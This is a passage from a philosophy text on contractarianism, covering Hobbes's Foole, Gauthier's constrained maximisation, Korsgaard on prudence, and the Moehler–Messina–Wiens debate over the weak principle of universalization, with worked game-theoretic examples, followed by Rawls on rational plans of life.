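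Hobbes can explain how people who disagree about what is good can still agree about morality. In the state of nature, each person's appetite is the measure of good and evil, but everyone agrees that peace is good, and therefore that the means to peace are good. Their agreement depends on the ends they happen to have, as Ada and Bruno's agreement about the hospital did.

It would therefore be misleading to say that Hobbes derives morality from rationality alone. In *Contractarianism*, Moehler criticises other contractarians for describing their project this way because, he says, contractarians also need assumptions about human nature, the conditions of cooperation and the interests people share. His own theory starts from people with an overriding interest in lasting peace. Such assumptions need not be moral, but the argument depends heavily on them, as the second step shows. Hobbes argues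 that even if people are unequal by nature, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This gives a strong man reason to treat others as equals if they can hurt him by refusing, but not if he has loyal guards and they have no weapons.

### People who do not put survival first

The first step also has exceptions, many of which Hobbes mentions himself. He says that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge, and that men fight over a word or a smile. He adds that poor and hardy men, and men ambitious for military command, tend to prolong wars because nobody can win military honour in peacetime.

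Suppose an officer called Marek gives a utility of 1 to military fame, 0.3 to a long and quiet life, and 0 to an early death. A war would give him a 40% chance of fame and a 60% chance of dying young. Its expected utility for him is (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.4, which is higher than the 0.3 he would get from peace, so he prefers war. He knows the risks, and his preferences satisfy the axioms.

Hobbes could answer that many lovers of glory don't know their own minds. He observes that vain men rush into danger and then retreat if they can, because an excuse may repair their honour but they can't get their lives back. This is a shrewd remark about men who valued their lives more than they thought, but Marek isn't mistaken about how much he values his.

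A better answer is to change what brings honour. Hobbes says that private duels will always be honourable until refusing to fight brings honour and issuing a challenge brings disgrace. If a sovereign gave Marek an even chance of equal fame for draining marshes, with a long and quiet life if he failed, peace would be worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65 to him. He would then have reason to keep the peace without wanting fame any less. This works only if he wants admiration, since draining marshes would not satisfy a desire for victory in battle for its own sake.

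If nothing will make Marek peaceful, other people still have reason to restrain him. Hobbes compares a man who won't accommodate himself to others to a stone so irregular that builders throw it away. But other people's reason to restrain Marek doesn't give him a reason to be peaceful.

In one passage Hobbes seems to condemn an end as irrational. His seventh law forbids revenge that does no future good. He argues that because an end always lies in the future, such revenge is glorying "to no end" and therefore contrary to reason. But the avenger does have a future end, which is to see his enemy suffer. Hobbes himself had defined revengefulness as a desire to hurt someone so that he will condemn something he has done, and that too lies in the future. His other argument, that revenge leads to war, is a good reason to avoid it only for people who want peace more than revenge.

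Salvation raises a different difficulty, because some people think they will earn a reward in heaven by killing or deposing their sovereign. Hobbes replies that nobody has natural knowledge of what happens after death, still less of a reward for breaking faith. People believe in such a reward only because others claim to have learned of it supernaturally, or to know of someone who did through a chain of acquaintances. He also rejects the suggestion that a man might win heaven by injustice, saying that the only imaginable way there is to keep covenants.

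Both replies are about beliefs. They may well persuade a rebel who wants to reach heaven and has relied on a preacher's word, much as the laboratory's finding persuaded Lena to stop caring about her painting. They have less effect on a woman who obeys God for God's own sake and expects no reward, although she too may be wrong about what God commands. If she would rather die than deny her faith, telling her that she will die gives her no new reason to deny it.

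Hobbes's argument can still hold in some of these cases because people who rank something above life usually have to stay alive to pursue it. A monk who would die to protect his library may also want thirty quiet years to copy the books. The argument therefore requires only that each person's ends, taken together, do better under peace than under war, even if survival doesn't come first among them. This is true of most people but not of Marek. On Hobbes's definition, a law of nature still forbids Marek to endanger his life. But if good is relative to desire, this "theorem" gives him a decisive reason only if he cares enough about staying alive.

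### The Foole

Even someone who badly wants peace may wonder whether he has to keep every agreement that makes it possible. Hobbes has a character he calls the "Foole" raise this challenge to his third law. The Foole admits that there are covenants and that breaking them is injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when a man could gain so much by it, such as a kingdom, that he would no longer have to fear what anyone said or did about it.

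Hobbes answers only for cases in which the other party has already performed or a power exists to enforce the agreement. Where neither condition holds, he thinks there is no valid covenant to break. He argues first that an action that could be expected to destroy a man is not reasonable just because an unforeseeable accident makes it turn out well. Second, he argues that nobody can survive in a condition of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so no society will knowingly admit him or keep him. He can stay only because of other people's errors, and he can't reasonably rely on those for his safety.

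This is good advice for most people, who tend to overestimate their chances of escaping detection, but it has a gap as a general proof. The Foole speaks mostly "in his heart", and nobody learns his view from a secret breach of covenant. Suppose he would gain 10 by breaking a promise undetected and lose 1,000 if he were discovered. He can then expect to gain if the chance of discovery is less than about 1 in 100. Such chances may be rare, but Hobbes's reply doesn't rule them out. He treats rebellion in the same way, arguing that a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed and that if he does he will teach others to rebel against him. But a rebel with excellent odds and a reliable army might still expect to gain.

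Hobbes and the Foole agree that an action is reasonable if it benefits the agent, but they disagree about which actions do. Gauthier thinks Hobbes conceded too much by arguing on these terms. Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* that Gauthier takes the Foole to believe that a good reason for making an agreement is a reason for keeping it only if keeping it also benefits the agent. Gauthier tries to show that this belief is mistaken even for someone who cares only about getting what she wants.

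### Gauthier on value and preference

Gauthier defends the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. But economists identify rationality with maximising one's utility, and it is hard to see how constraining such maximisation could be rational. Gauthier starts his answer from situations in which, if people maximise their own utility directly, everyone ends up worse off than they all could have been.

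For Gauthier, value is a measure of preference. It is subjective, because nothing has value apart from people's attitudes, and relative, because each person's preferences determine only what is valuable from her own standpoint. Someone could accept that value is subjective but deny that it is relative, holding that everyone has reason to satisfy everyone's preferences. Gauthier rejects that view. Bruno's love of the monument makes it valuable for him, but Ada has no reason to promote it unless doing so serves something she wants.

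Gauthier puts two conditions on preferences. They must be coherent, in roughly the sense of the axioms of expected utility theory, and they must be considered. A preference is considered if it is stable under experience and reflection and the person's actions fit what she says she wants. A man who says he values his health above whisky but drinks heavily every night does not meet the second condition. He can meet it by drinking less or by admitting that he prefers the whisky.

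These conditions are weaker than Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and exclude very little. A cruel man's preferences might fail them if he is confused, but can satisfy both if he has thought about cruelty for years and still enjoys it.

Moore describes Gauthier's starting point as a self-interested, "non-tuist" maximiser of utility. A non-tuist takes no interest in the interests of the people she is dealing with, though she may care about other things. Gauthier doesn't need to assume that everyone is like this. If even a non-tuist has reason to accept moral constraints, the authority of those constraints doesn't depend on sympathy, which people may lack.

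### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

Recall the two neighbours, one of whom wants above all to be rich and the other to have time for prayer. Suppose they agree to leave each other's crops alone. Each can keep the agreement or break it, and each gets the following utility, depending on what both do:

| | The other keeps it | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | u'' = 2/3 | 0 |
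| Break it | 1 | u' = 1/3 |

Each neighbour gets more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. If the other keeps it, breaking it yields 1 instead of 2/3, and if the other breaks it, 1/3 instead of 0. But if both break it, each gets 1/3, when each would have had 2/3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two charities with different causes could face the same problem.

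Gauthier calls someone a straightforward maximiser if she always does the best she can, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser will instead do her part in a joint plan if she expects the others to do theirs and the result would be close to optimal and fair. An outcome is optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. When a constrained maximiser believes she is dealing with straightforward maximisers, she behaves as they do, so she doesn't cooperate with people she expects to take advantage of her.

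Gauthier includes fairness because others would offer almost nothing to a person they knew would accept any deal slightly better than no cooperation. His constrained maximiser is therefore "narrowly compliant", meaning that she refuses deals that are too far from fair. On his account, fair terms are those that rational bargainers would reach if they compared how much each was giving up relative to what each could hope to gain. He also rules out bargaining with advantages gained by making others worse off, so a thief can't count what he has stolen as part of his starting position.

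*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, by Sobel, describes Gauthier as weighing two competing arguments about whether a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser. The first rests on the assumption that people's chances of meeting someone cooperative don't depend on their own dispositions. If r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, a straightforward maximiser then expects r × 1 + (1 − r)u', and a constrained maximiser expects ru'' + (1 − r)u'. Since 1 is greater than u'', it is better, on this argument, to be a straightforward maximiser.

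But constrained maximisers don't cooperate with everyone. In the second argument, Gauthier supposes that people are transparent, so everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Others won't enter agreements with a straightforward maximiser because they can see what he would do, so he has nobody to exploit and always gets u'. A constrained maximiser still gets ru'' + (1 − r)u', which is greater as long as there are any others like her. If half the population is constrained, she expects 1/2 and he expects 1/3.

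### When people can only partly read each other

Real people can at least sometimes hide their intentions, so Gauthier supposes that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but can't be certain. He introduces two more probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. The second, q, is the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet, because he recognises her disposition but she mistakes him for another constrained maximiser.

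In all other cases both get u'. With probability rp, a constrained maximiser cooperates successfully and gains u'' − u' over that baseline. With probability (1 − r)q, someone exploits her and she loses u'. So she expects

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximiser exploits someone with probability rq, and gains 1 − u' when he does. So he expects

u' + rq(1 − u').

The first total is greater than the second if and only if

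p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

This is the general condition that Esmaeili reports from Gauthier. With u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r, so the condition becomes

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if p is more than three times q. Suppose that constrained maximisers recognise each other two-thirds of the time (p) and are exploited in one-fifth of their encounters with straightforward maximisers (q). Then p/q is 10/3, and a constrained maximiser expects about 0.411, slightly more than a straightforward maximiser's 0.400.

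The required ratio of p to q depends on how many people are already constrained maximisers. If they make up a tenth of the population, p must be more than eleven times q. If almost everyone is constrained, p must be only slightly more than twice q. With the recognition rates just given, constraint is advantageous only if more than three-sevenths of the population, or about 43%, are constrained. Larger gains from cooperation lower the required ratio. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, p must be only 1.25 times q when half the population is constrained.

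Gauthier adds that people have reason to get better at judging whether others are sincere. If someone doesn't benefit from constraint because she is a poor judge of character, he thinks her mistake is neglecting this skill. But straightforward maximisers have just as much reason to get better at pretending, so each side may match the other's improvements.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats r as a fixed fact about other people. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits one rational person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. He finds that when two rational people face each other and each is choosing between constrained and straightforward maximization, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. Because of the 43% threshold, a person who expects most others to choose constraint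 has reason to choose it too, but a person who expects them not to has reason to be straightforward, and each may know that the other is reasoning this way. Gauthier shows that constraint can be rational in a cooperative society, but it is much less clear that rational people could use his argument to create one.

### Whether a useful disposition makes each act rational

Suppose constraint does have the higher expected utility, and the neighbour who wants to be rich has sincerely become a constrained maximiser. The other neighbour has kept her side of the agreement and gone away for the winter. Nobody would ever know if he took her crops. He would get 2/3 by keeping his word and 1 by breaking it, so why should he keep it?

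As MacIntosh outlines it in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's answer is that it is rational for the agent to act on the disposition because acquiring it gave him the highest utility he could practically attain. The obvious objection is that acting on the disposition may not be rational even if acquiring it had that benefit.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so that the robber can no longer influence him with threats. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

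Gauthier could reply that a drugged man isn't choosing, while a constrained maximiser deliberates and acts for reasons. That difference is real, but other useful dispositions also involve deliberate choice. A country might deter its enemies by being sincerely disposed to answer any attack with a nuclear strike that would destroy both sides. If an enemy attacks anyway, launching the strike will achieve nothing that anyone wants. Launching it hardly seems rational merely because the disposition was worth the risk.

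Gauthier came to treat threats differently from assurances. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) argues that a person should carry out a plan only if she can still expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. The neighbour passes this test, since 2/3 is better than the 1/3 he would have had without an agreement, but the country whose deterrent has failed does not. This deals with the worst cases, but a follower of the Foole will still ask why the neighbour should compare his position with what would have happened without the agreement, when he can have 1 instead of 2/3 and would prefer it.

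Gauthier's argument faces a further difficulty when nobody has actually made an agreement. A man who promised to leave the crops alone at least gained something from his promise. But Gauthier also wants people to comply with the terms that rational bargainers *would* have reached. A person would have made many bargains in imaginary situations, and most of them give her no reason to do anything now. Gauthier needs to explain why this one does, and the usefulness of keeping real promises doesn't explain it.

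In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), Gauthier revised the theory more deeply, replacing constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto-optimisation. A rational person who interacts with willing cooperators now aims from the start at an outcome that is optimal and fair, and doesn't need to show that a disposition to do so maximises her own utility. This removes the awkward step from disposition to act. It also gives up the earlier theory's most striking claim, that anyone who accepted only the economists' idea of rationality would have to accept morality as well. Someone who asks why she should optimise jointly when she could do better alone has rejected Gauthier's new premise, and the four axioms don't require her to accept it. Rawls had argued all along that a willingness to keep fair terms is a separate capacity from the pursuit of one's own good.

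### What happens to the ends

Even if all the objections fail and the neighbour does have reason to leave the crops alone, he still wants above all to be rich, and the woman next door still wants time to pray. He has learned not to pursue wealth by stealing from people who would otherwise cooperate with him, but Gauthier has given him no reason to think that wealth is worth less than he supposed, or that prayer is worth more.

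The condition on p/q depends only on how much utility each outcome has for each party and on how well they can recognise each other's dispositions, so it would be the same whether the neighbours were collecting stamps or planning persecutions. Caligula could be a scrupulous constrained maximiser who keeps every treaty with emperors strong enough to be useful to him and still tortures prisoners, because the rules protect people whose cooperation he needs and the prisoners have nothing to offer. His preferences are coherent and considered, so he meets Gauthier's conditions on value.

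Living by such rules may change what a person cares about. Others can partly see what she is like, so she might find more partners if she sincerely cares about fairness than if she only calculates. This gives her a reason to cultivate that concern. If she succeeds, keeping agreements becomes one of her final ends, as surgery did for Kate. The payoffs in the table then have to change too, because exploiting her neighbour may no longer be the outcome she likes best. But she had reason to cultivate the new end only because it served her original ones. A person whose victims could never refuse to deal with him would not have had that reason.

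## Whether shared prudence selects one moral rule

Hobbes and Gauthier both argue from what people stand to gain over time, so their arguments give little reason to be moral to someone who cares only about today. A contractarian could reply that such a person is irrational, because a rational person wants to satisfy her desires as fully as possible over her whole life. If that were true, rationality would give everyone a common end, and the contractarian could look for the moral rule that serves it best.

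### Prudence as a view of the good

Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that means-end reasoning does not give anyone the end of maximising the satisfaction of their own desires. She criticises the "instrumental egoist", who believes both that a rational person pursues this end and that the only principle of practical reason is to take the means to one's ends. The means-end principle does not specify which ends to pursue, but the egoist's principle requires everyone to pursue maximum satisfaction and to prefer it to anything else they want when the two conflict. The egoist's principle must therefore have some other source.

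The egoist will answer that maximum satisfaction is only the fullest achievement of the ends a person already has, not an additional end. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that since each person's happiness is a good to her, the sum of everyone's happiness must be good too. The largest sum may require one person to give up her own happiness, and she can reasonably ask why she should. Within a single life, too, the largest total of satisfaction may require someone to give up something she badly wants. Suppose a woman is terrified of the dentist's drill. She agrees that a filling today would spare her a worse toothache next year, but today she most wants to avoid the drill. Telling her that she would get more satisfaction overall by going doesn't help, because she already accepts that and is asking why it should decide the matter.

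Some egoists would say that she doesn't *really* want to avoid the drill, just as people say that someone about to drink white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, doesn't really want to drink it. But the woman has no false belief, and a heroin addict who knows what the drug is doing to him may have none either. Korsgaard adds that if everyone's real desires always agreed with prudence, people could be imprudent only by mistake, and a principle of prudence would require nothing of anyone.

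It is also unclear what the egoist wants people to maximise. Korsgaard retells a story Rawls used in his classes, about a man leaving for a war in which he may die. The devil offers him a choice. Either his family will flourish while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they are flourishing. He will forget having chosen. The second option would make him feel more satisfied, but he loves his family and so has every reason to choose the first. If the egoist means that people should bring about as much as possible of what they want, rather than maximise the feeling of satisfaction, he has to say how much each desire counts. He could weigh desires by how good a reason there is to satisfy each one, but then he is only telling people to do what they have most reason to do. If he weighs them by how strongly people feel them, he is relying on a particular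 theory of the good, which Korsgaard traces to the British empiricists.

A decision theorist can avoid most of this, because a utility function only represents a person's preferences, including how much she cares about next year. But the theorist then gives up the shared end. The woman who ranks avoiding the drill above having healthy teeth can satisfy all four axioms. A contractarian who needs people to care about the future therefore has to assume that they do. This assumption may be true of most people, and it isn't a moral one.

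### Moehler's prudent agent and his principle

Moehler makes this assumption openly. His model agent, *homo prudens*, values her life and the gains she expects from lasting peace more than winning any particular conflict. He asks what rule such people would choose for disputes that put peace at risk after custom, dialogue and appeals to an arbitrator have all failed. Where people share moral ideals, they can rely on those instead.

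Moehler calls his rule the weak principle of universalization. If there are enough of the disputed goods, each party starts from a minimum standard of living that meets her basic needs. Above that level, the parties share the goods according to their relative bargaining power. Moehler regards this rule as a weak version of Kant's categorical imperative, which permits people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. He wants to derive the weak version from Hobbes's assumptions.

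For the part about bargaining power, he uses a solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Each side's gain is what it gets beyond what it would have without an agreement, and the solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains largest. If 100 units are at stake and each side would get 30 by fighting, an equal division gives gains of 20 and 20, with a product of 400, while a division of 60 and 40 gives gains of 30 and 10, with a product of 300. Nash's solution is therefore 50 each. If one side would get 40 by fighting and the other 20, the solution gives the stronger side 60 and the weaker side 40.

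Moehler imagines people choosing a rule without knowing whether they will be the stronger or the weaker party in future conflicts. He argues that they would insist on two conditions:

- The rule must let each party defend her interests as fully as her actual capacities allow. Real people will use whatever power they have, as Hobbes's Foole would, so a rule that ignored this wouldn't last.
- The rule must secure each party's basic needs as the starting point for settling the conflict, where the goods permit. Otherwise people who can't survive under the rule will take what they need by force.

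### The peace game

Moehler presented this argument informally, as a "peace game" between prudent agents. In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) built a formal model of it to see which assumptions its conclusion depends on. They note that *homo prudens* prefers peace on nearly any terms, and that the theory leaves out people who would rather fight than give up their favourite moral principle. It would presumably also leave out Marek, the officer who preferred war to a quiet life.

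In their model, two players called Rowan and Collins face the same kind of conflict over and over again. Each time, each player picks a rule for dividing V units of goods. If they pick the same rule, they divide the goods peacefully. If not, they fight, which destroys c units, and Rowan ends up with a proportion p of what is left. So if they fight,

Rowan gets p(V − c) and Collins gets (1 − p)(V − c).

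Let V be 100, c be 40 and p be 1/2. Fighting then leaves 60 units, and each player expects 30 of them.

Moehler seems to consider only three rules: give Rowan everything, give Collins everything, or follow the weak principle. If nobody's basic needs exceed 30, the weak principle gives each player 50. The table lists Rowan's payoff first in each pair.

| | Collins picks "all to Rowan" | Collins picks "all to Collins" | Collins picks the weak principle |
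|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan picks "all to Rowan" | 100, 0 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Rowan picks "all to Collins" | 30, 30 | 0, 100 | 30, 30 |
| Rowan picks the weak principle | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only her own. It is an equilibrium for both players to follow the weak principle, because a player who abandons it gets 30 instead of 50. It is also an equilibrium for both players always to demand everything. They then fight every time, but neither can gain by giving in, because she would get nothing instead of 30.

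Messina and Wiens think Moehler can set this second equilibrium aside. Neither player would offer the other everything, because some other choice always does better. Once both players know this, demanding everything yields at most 30, while the weak principle yields 30 at worst and 50 at best. A prudent player will therefore choose the weak principle. Moehler's argument is good if these three rules are the only options.

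### The folk theorem

But people can think of many other rules. Suppose Rowan and Collins consider a fixed division of 38 units to Rowan and 62 to Collins. If Rowan expects Collins to stick to it, he gets 38 by going along and 30 by refusing. Collins has even less reason to refuse. Both players likewise have reason to accept any fixed division that gives each of them more than 30, so Rowan's share can be anything between 30 and 70. Even if the units can't be split, there are 39 such divisions, all of them peaceful, easy to follow and free of waste. Moehler can't exclude them for relying on moral assumptions, because the players can accept 38 units for Rowan without thinking it his just share.

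More complicated arrangements are possible too. The folk theorem in game theory applies to games that players repeat with no known final round. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, any achievable pair of average payoffs can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than conflict would give them.

For example, Rowan and Collins might take turns having all 100 units, averaging 50 each. When it is Collins's turn, Rowan could get 30 by fighting instead of nothing. But if Collins would respond by fighting in every later round, Rowan would lose his future turns. Suppose each round of delay multiplies a unit's value by δ. If Rowan waits, he can expect 100δ + 100δ³ + 100δ⁵ + …, or 100δ/(1 − δ²). If he fights, he gets 30 in every round, which is worth 30/(1 − δ). Waiting is better when δ is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43, so the players need only moderate patience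 to keep taking turns.

Moehler objects that strategies like this one, in which peace depends on threats, can't ensure stable cooperation, and that the folk theorem doesn't describe the kind of interaction he has in mind. He may be right about taking turns, but the fixed divisions don't depend on the theorem. Going along with 38 units is better for Rowan than fighting even if the two never meet again, and the division involves no threats about later rounds. So the objection leaves 38 of the 39 divisions as rivals to the weak principle.

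### Identifying equilibria and selecting one

An equilibrium is an arrangement that each person has reason to follow if the others do. There can be more than one, so identifying the equilibria is not enough to select the one that people will or should follow. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and a visitor who knows this still has to find out which side the locals use.

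Messina and Wiens argue that Moehler's condition about bargaining power confuses the two. Suppose a fight would leave 60 units, of which Rowan, the better fighter, expects to get 40 and Collins 20. Nash's solution would then give Rowan 60. But if Collins is going to insist on equal shares, it is rational for Rowan to agree, because he gets 50 by agreeing and 40 by fighting. Equal shares and the Nash division are both equilibria. Rowan's greater strength rules out shares of less than 40 for him, but it doesn't require that he get 60.

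Rowan could do better if he could bind himself in advance to refuse anything less than 60. Nash's bargaining problem comes from cooperative game theory, in which players can make binding agreements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains. In Moehler's peace game, negotiation has already failed, and nobody can make binding commitments.

Facts about strength can still help people to coordinate. If everyone knows that Rowan is stronger and this stands out as the obvious basis for a division, each may expect the other to choose it. But equal division stands out too, perhaps more. The economist Ken Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, proposes instead that norms of fairness evolved among our prehuman ancestors as a way of selecting one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in their dealings with one another. If this is correct, it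 explains why people in the same society often agree on a division. It doesn't make that division the only rational one, since a group with a different history could have settled on another. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, The Game of Life and The Shadow of the Future*, adds that Binmore's treatment of morality depends on how one handles games of limited length.

### The guarantee of basic needs

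Moehler might settle for the more modest claim that prudent people would at least prefer the weak principle to Nash's solution. Messina and Wiens test this by supposing that one player is too weak to meet her needs by fighting. Let Rowan be strong enough to get three-quarters of the 60 units left after a fight, so that he expects 45 and Collins expects 15. On their reading of the weak principle, Collins first receives enough of the disputed goods to make up the shortfall in her needs, and the players then bargain over the remainder as if she could already meet her needs without an agreement. Applying their formulas to two levels of need gives these divisions:

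| Collins's basic needs | Nash's solution | The weak principle, as Messina and Wiens read it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Rowan 65, Collins 35 | Rowan 55, Collins 45 |
| 40 | Rowan 65, Collins 35 | Rowan 40, Collins 60 |

If Collins needs 25 units, Nash's solution already gives her enough, and Rowan has no reason to hand over another ten. If she needs 40, Nash's solution leaves her short, and she might threaten to fight unless Rowan accepts the weak principle. But he would get only 40 under that principle and expects 45 from a fight, so he will let her carry out the threat. Messina and Wiens prove that whenever Nash's solution leaves the weaker player below her needs, the weak principle gives the stronger player less than he would get by fighting.

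This result is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on how they read the principle. On their reading, the 25 units that Collins lacks benefit her twice, since she receives them outright and also bargains from a higher starting point. A simpler reading only raises her starting point from 15 to 40 and then applies Nash's solution to the full 100 units. Rowan then gets 52.5 units and Collins gets 47.5, which Rowan prefers to fighting.

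The model's treatment of need is also a problem. Messina and Wiens assume that each unit is worth the same to a player. On that assumption, Collins does better with 35 units than with the 15 she would get from a fight, so she has no good reason to start one. But if she will die with anything less than 40, then 35 may be worth no more to her than 15. Her threat to fight is then credible, and Rowan has a reason to make sure she gets 40.

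Collins's bargaining partner doesn't yet have a reason to follow the weak principle. He could keep 60 units and give Collins exactly 40, which would meet her needs and leave him better off than under either reading of the principle. Moehler requires that people's needs be secure before the bargaining starts. This is a stronger condition than securing them in the final division, and Moehler needs a separate argument for it.

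### Moehler's reply

Moehler answered in 2023 that his critics had misunderstood what contractarians are trying to do. He says contractarians try to derive moral conclusions from assumptions that are not moral in the traditional sense, and that rational choice theory is only one of these. He concedes that the theory by itself supports several bargaining principles and often can't decide among them. He also agrees that many doubts would be justified if contractarians were trying to derive morality from rational choice theory alone, but he says this was never their aim, even if Gauthier and Rawls sometimes described it that way.

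The other assumptions, about human nature, cooperation and shared interests, make up what Moehler calls the context of choice. Its main function is to narrow the options, often to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* similarly describes contract theories as models whose parameters vary by theorist. Moehler insists that an assumption can be normative without being moral, like the principle that contradictory statements can't both be true. He places his two conditions in this category because he thinks prudent people in Hobbes's state of nature would demand them as a means to peace.

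Moehler also complains that Messina and Wiens leave out much of what makes peace valuable. Their players survive every fight and return for the next round, whereas in a real conflict someone who falls below her minimum may drop out. Messina and Wiens also keep the total at 100 units in every round, which ignores the wealth that people accumulate when they stop destroying things. These gains are central to Moehler's argument that people's needs must be secure from the start. If the rule guaranteed only that people leave each conflict with enough to live on, the weakest might stay at subsistence forever while others grew richer, and he thinks they would refuse to join a society on those terms. He appeals to Hobbes's remark that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

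### How much of the dispute is about the aim

On the question of what rational choice theory can do alone, the two sides now agree. Messina and Wiens say that it allows many rules, and Moehler says so too. They had even suggested that he might defend his two conditions by citing facts about real people, which is close to what he does. Their complaint was that he gave the impression that the conditions followed from orthodox rationality. He replies that he never meant this, and they themselves quote a passage from his book *Minimal Morality* that appeals to human needs and circumstances as well as to instrumental rationality. So a good part of the dispute is about how to describe the project. (Adrian Piper objects more generally that additions like these beg the question against people with other values.)

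But Moehler also claims that anyone who grants his assumptions must accept the weak principle as the only justified rule. This doesn't follow merely from the assumptions being non-moral.

Suppose people must choose a rule without knowing how strong they will be. Suppose again that fighting would bring the stronger party 45 units and the weaker one 15, and that neither needs more than 15. The weak principle then coincides with Nash's solution and gives the stronger party 65 and the weaker one 35. Equal division would give each 50, so the stronger party would still do better than by fighting. A cautious person who might turn out to be either party seems to have good reason to prefer equal division, which is also peaceful and raises the worst outcome from 35 to 50.

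Moehler could answer that equal division sometimes fails. If the stronger party could get 60 by fighting, he won't settle for an equal share of 50, and Moehler wants a rule that works in the worst case. But another rule would handle this case by dividing equally unless someone could get half or more by fighting, and then giving him slightly more than he would win. Each party then gets more than by fighting whenever peace can benefit both, and the weaker party does at least as well as under Nash's solution. Moehler might find a prudential objection to this rule. His first condition excludes it, but he justifies that condition by saying that people will use what power they have, and a powerful person who uses his power against this rule ends up worse off.

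His complaints about the model have a similar limit. If Collins might die, or if her survival would make everyone richer, Rowan has more reason to be generous than Messina and Wiens allowed. But they had anticipated part of this reply, pointing out that larger or smaller concessions than the weak principle requires might increase future gains just as much. The weakest members of society also have reason to want some share of the growing wealth, but many different shares would give them a reason to join.

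### A repeated game with temptation

*Morality and Equality from Rationality Alone* (Louaas 2021) gives Moehler more formal support. Louaas starts from a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two neighbours, and argues that a joint venture is possible only if the final distribution of incomes is sufficiently egalitarian. He derives limits on each person's income that he takes to reproduce the weak principle. Moehler welcomes the model because it accounts for people's willingness to wait for future gains, though he adds that real people aren't infinitely patient. He also announced that a volume he was editing with John Thrasher would include a chapter by Louaas. *New Approaches to Social Contract Theory* (Moehler and Thrasher 2024) collects work, some of it formal, on social contracts for deeply divided societies.

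A small calculation illustrates why temptation favours equality. Suppose that in any round either player could seize all 100 units, but that the two would then fight in every later round for 30 each. If a unit in the next round is worth δ of a unit now, keeping the peace is worthwhile for a player only if her share is at least

100(1 − δ) + 30δ = 100 − 70δ.

When δ is 0.9, each player must get at least 37 units. When it is 0.8, each must get at least 44, so the division has to be nearly equal. When it is 0.7, each must get at least 51, and there aren't enough units for both.

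This is a real argument for limiting inequality, and it uses no moral premise. But it doesn't select one rule, because when δ is 0.9, any division that gives each player between 37 and 63 will hold. The limits also depend on how much the players care about the future, which, if Korsgaard is right, means-end reasoning doesn't settle. Two people with a δ of 0.7 may be making no mistake about means, yet no fixed division in this game would give both enough reason to keep the peace.

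## Rawls on the rational and the reasonable

John Rawls thinks that principles of justice depend on a willingness to deal fairly, which prudence can't supply. In his later terminology, people are *rational* in forming and pursuing a conception of their own good, and *reasonable* in being willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them when others do. *A Theory of Justice* (1971, later revised) contains an account of how one person rationally chooses a way of life and a procedure that uses rational choice to select principles for a whole society. Rawls first described the theory of justice as a part of rational choice theory, but he withdrew that description in 1985.

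### Choosing a plan of life

According to Rawls, the plan of life that it is rational for a person to follow determines what is good for her. Such a plan is not a timetable. She settles its general aims first and fills in the details as she learns more, just as she knows that she will always want to eat without deciding now what to have for dinner next year. Rawls gives three principles for comparing plans:

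- Effective means: when several options lead to the same goal and are otherwise equal, choose the one that achieves it best or at the lowest cost.
- Inclusiveness: prefer a plan that achieves all the aims of another plan and at least one more.
- Greater likelihood: when two plans have roughly the same aims, prefer the one that gives some of those aims a better chance of success and none of them a worse chance.

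A traveller choosing between Rome and Paris should go to Paris if she can do everything there that she wants to do in Rome, and something else as well. She should also choose Paris if she can do the same things in both cities, but some are more likely to go well in Paris and none are less likely to.

Rawls calls these "counting principles" because she can apply them by listing her aims and counting how many each plan achieves, without asking how much she wants each one. For the same reason, they often don't determine which plan is best. If Paris has the paintings she wants to see and Rome has the ruins, neither trip achieves everything the other does. The principles then leave her with a "maximal class" of plans, each better than any plan outside the class but neither better nor worse than the others in it.

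When Rawls applies inclusiveness to whole lives, it can direct a person to acquire final ends she doesn't yet have. Suppose Nadia is going to be a farmer and could also become a good musician without farming any less well. Inclusiveness favours the life with music in it. But Nadia may say that she has no interest in music and won't miss anything if she never acquires one.

Rawls anticipates this objection and offers two replies. The first is that a person's happiness depends partly on the proportion of her aims that she achieves. If Nadia would achieve three of her four farming aims, then succeeding at music as well would bring her to four out of five. But she could also reach three out of three by dropping the aim she can't achieve, so the reply favours narrow ambitions at least as much as wide ones.

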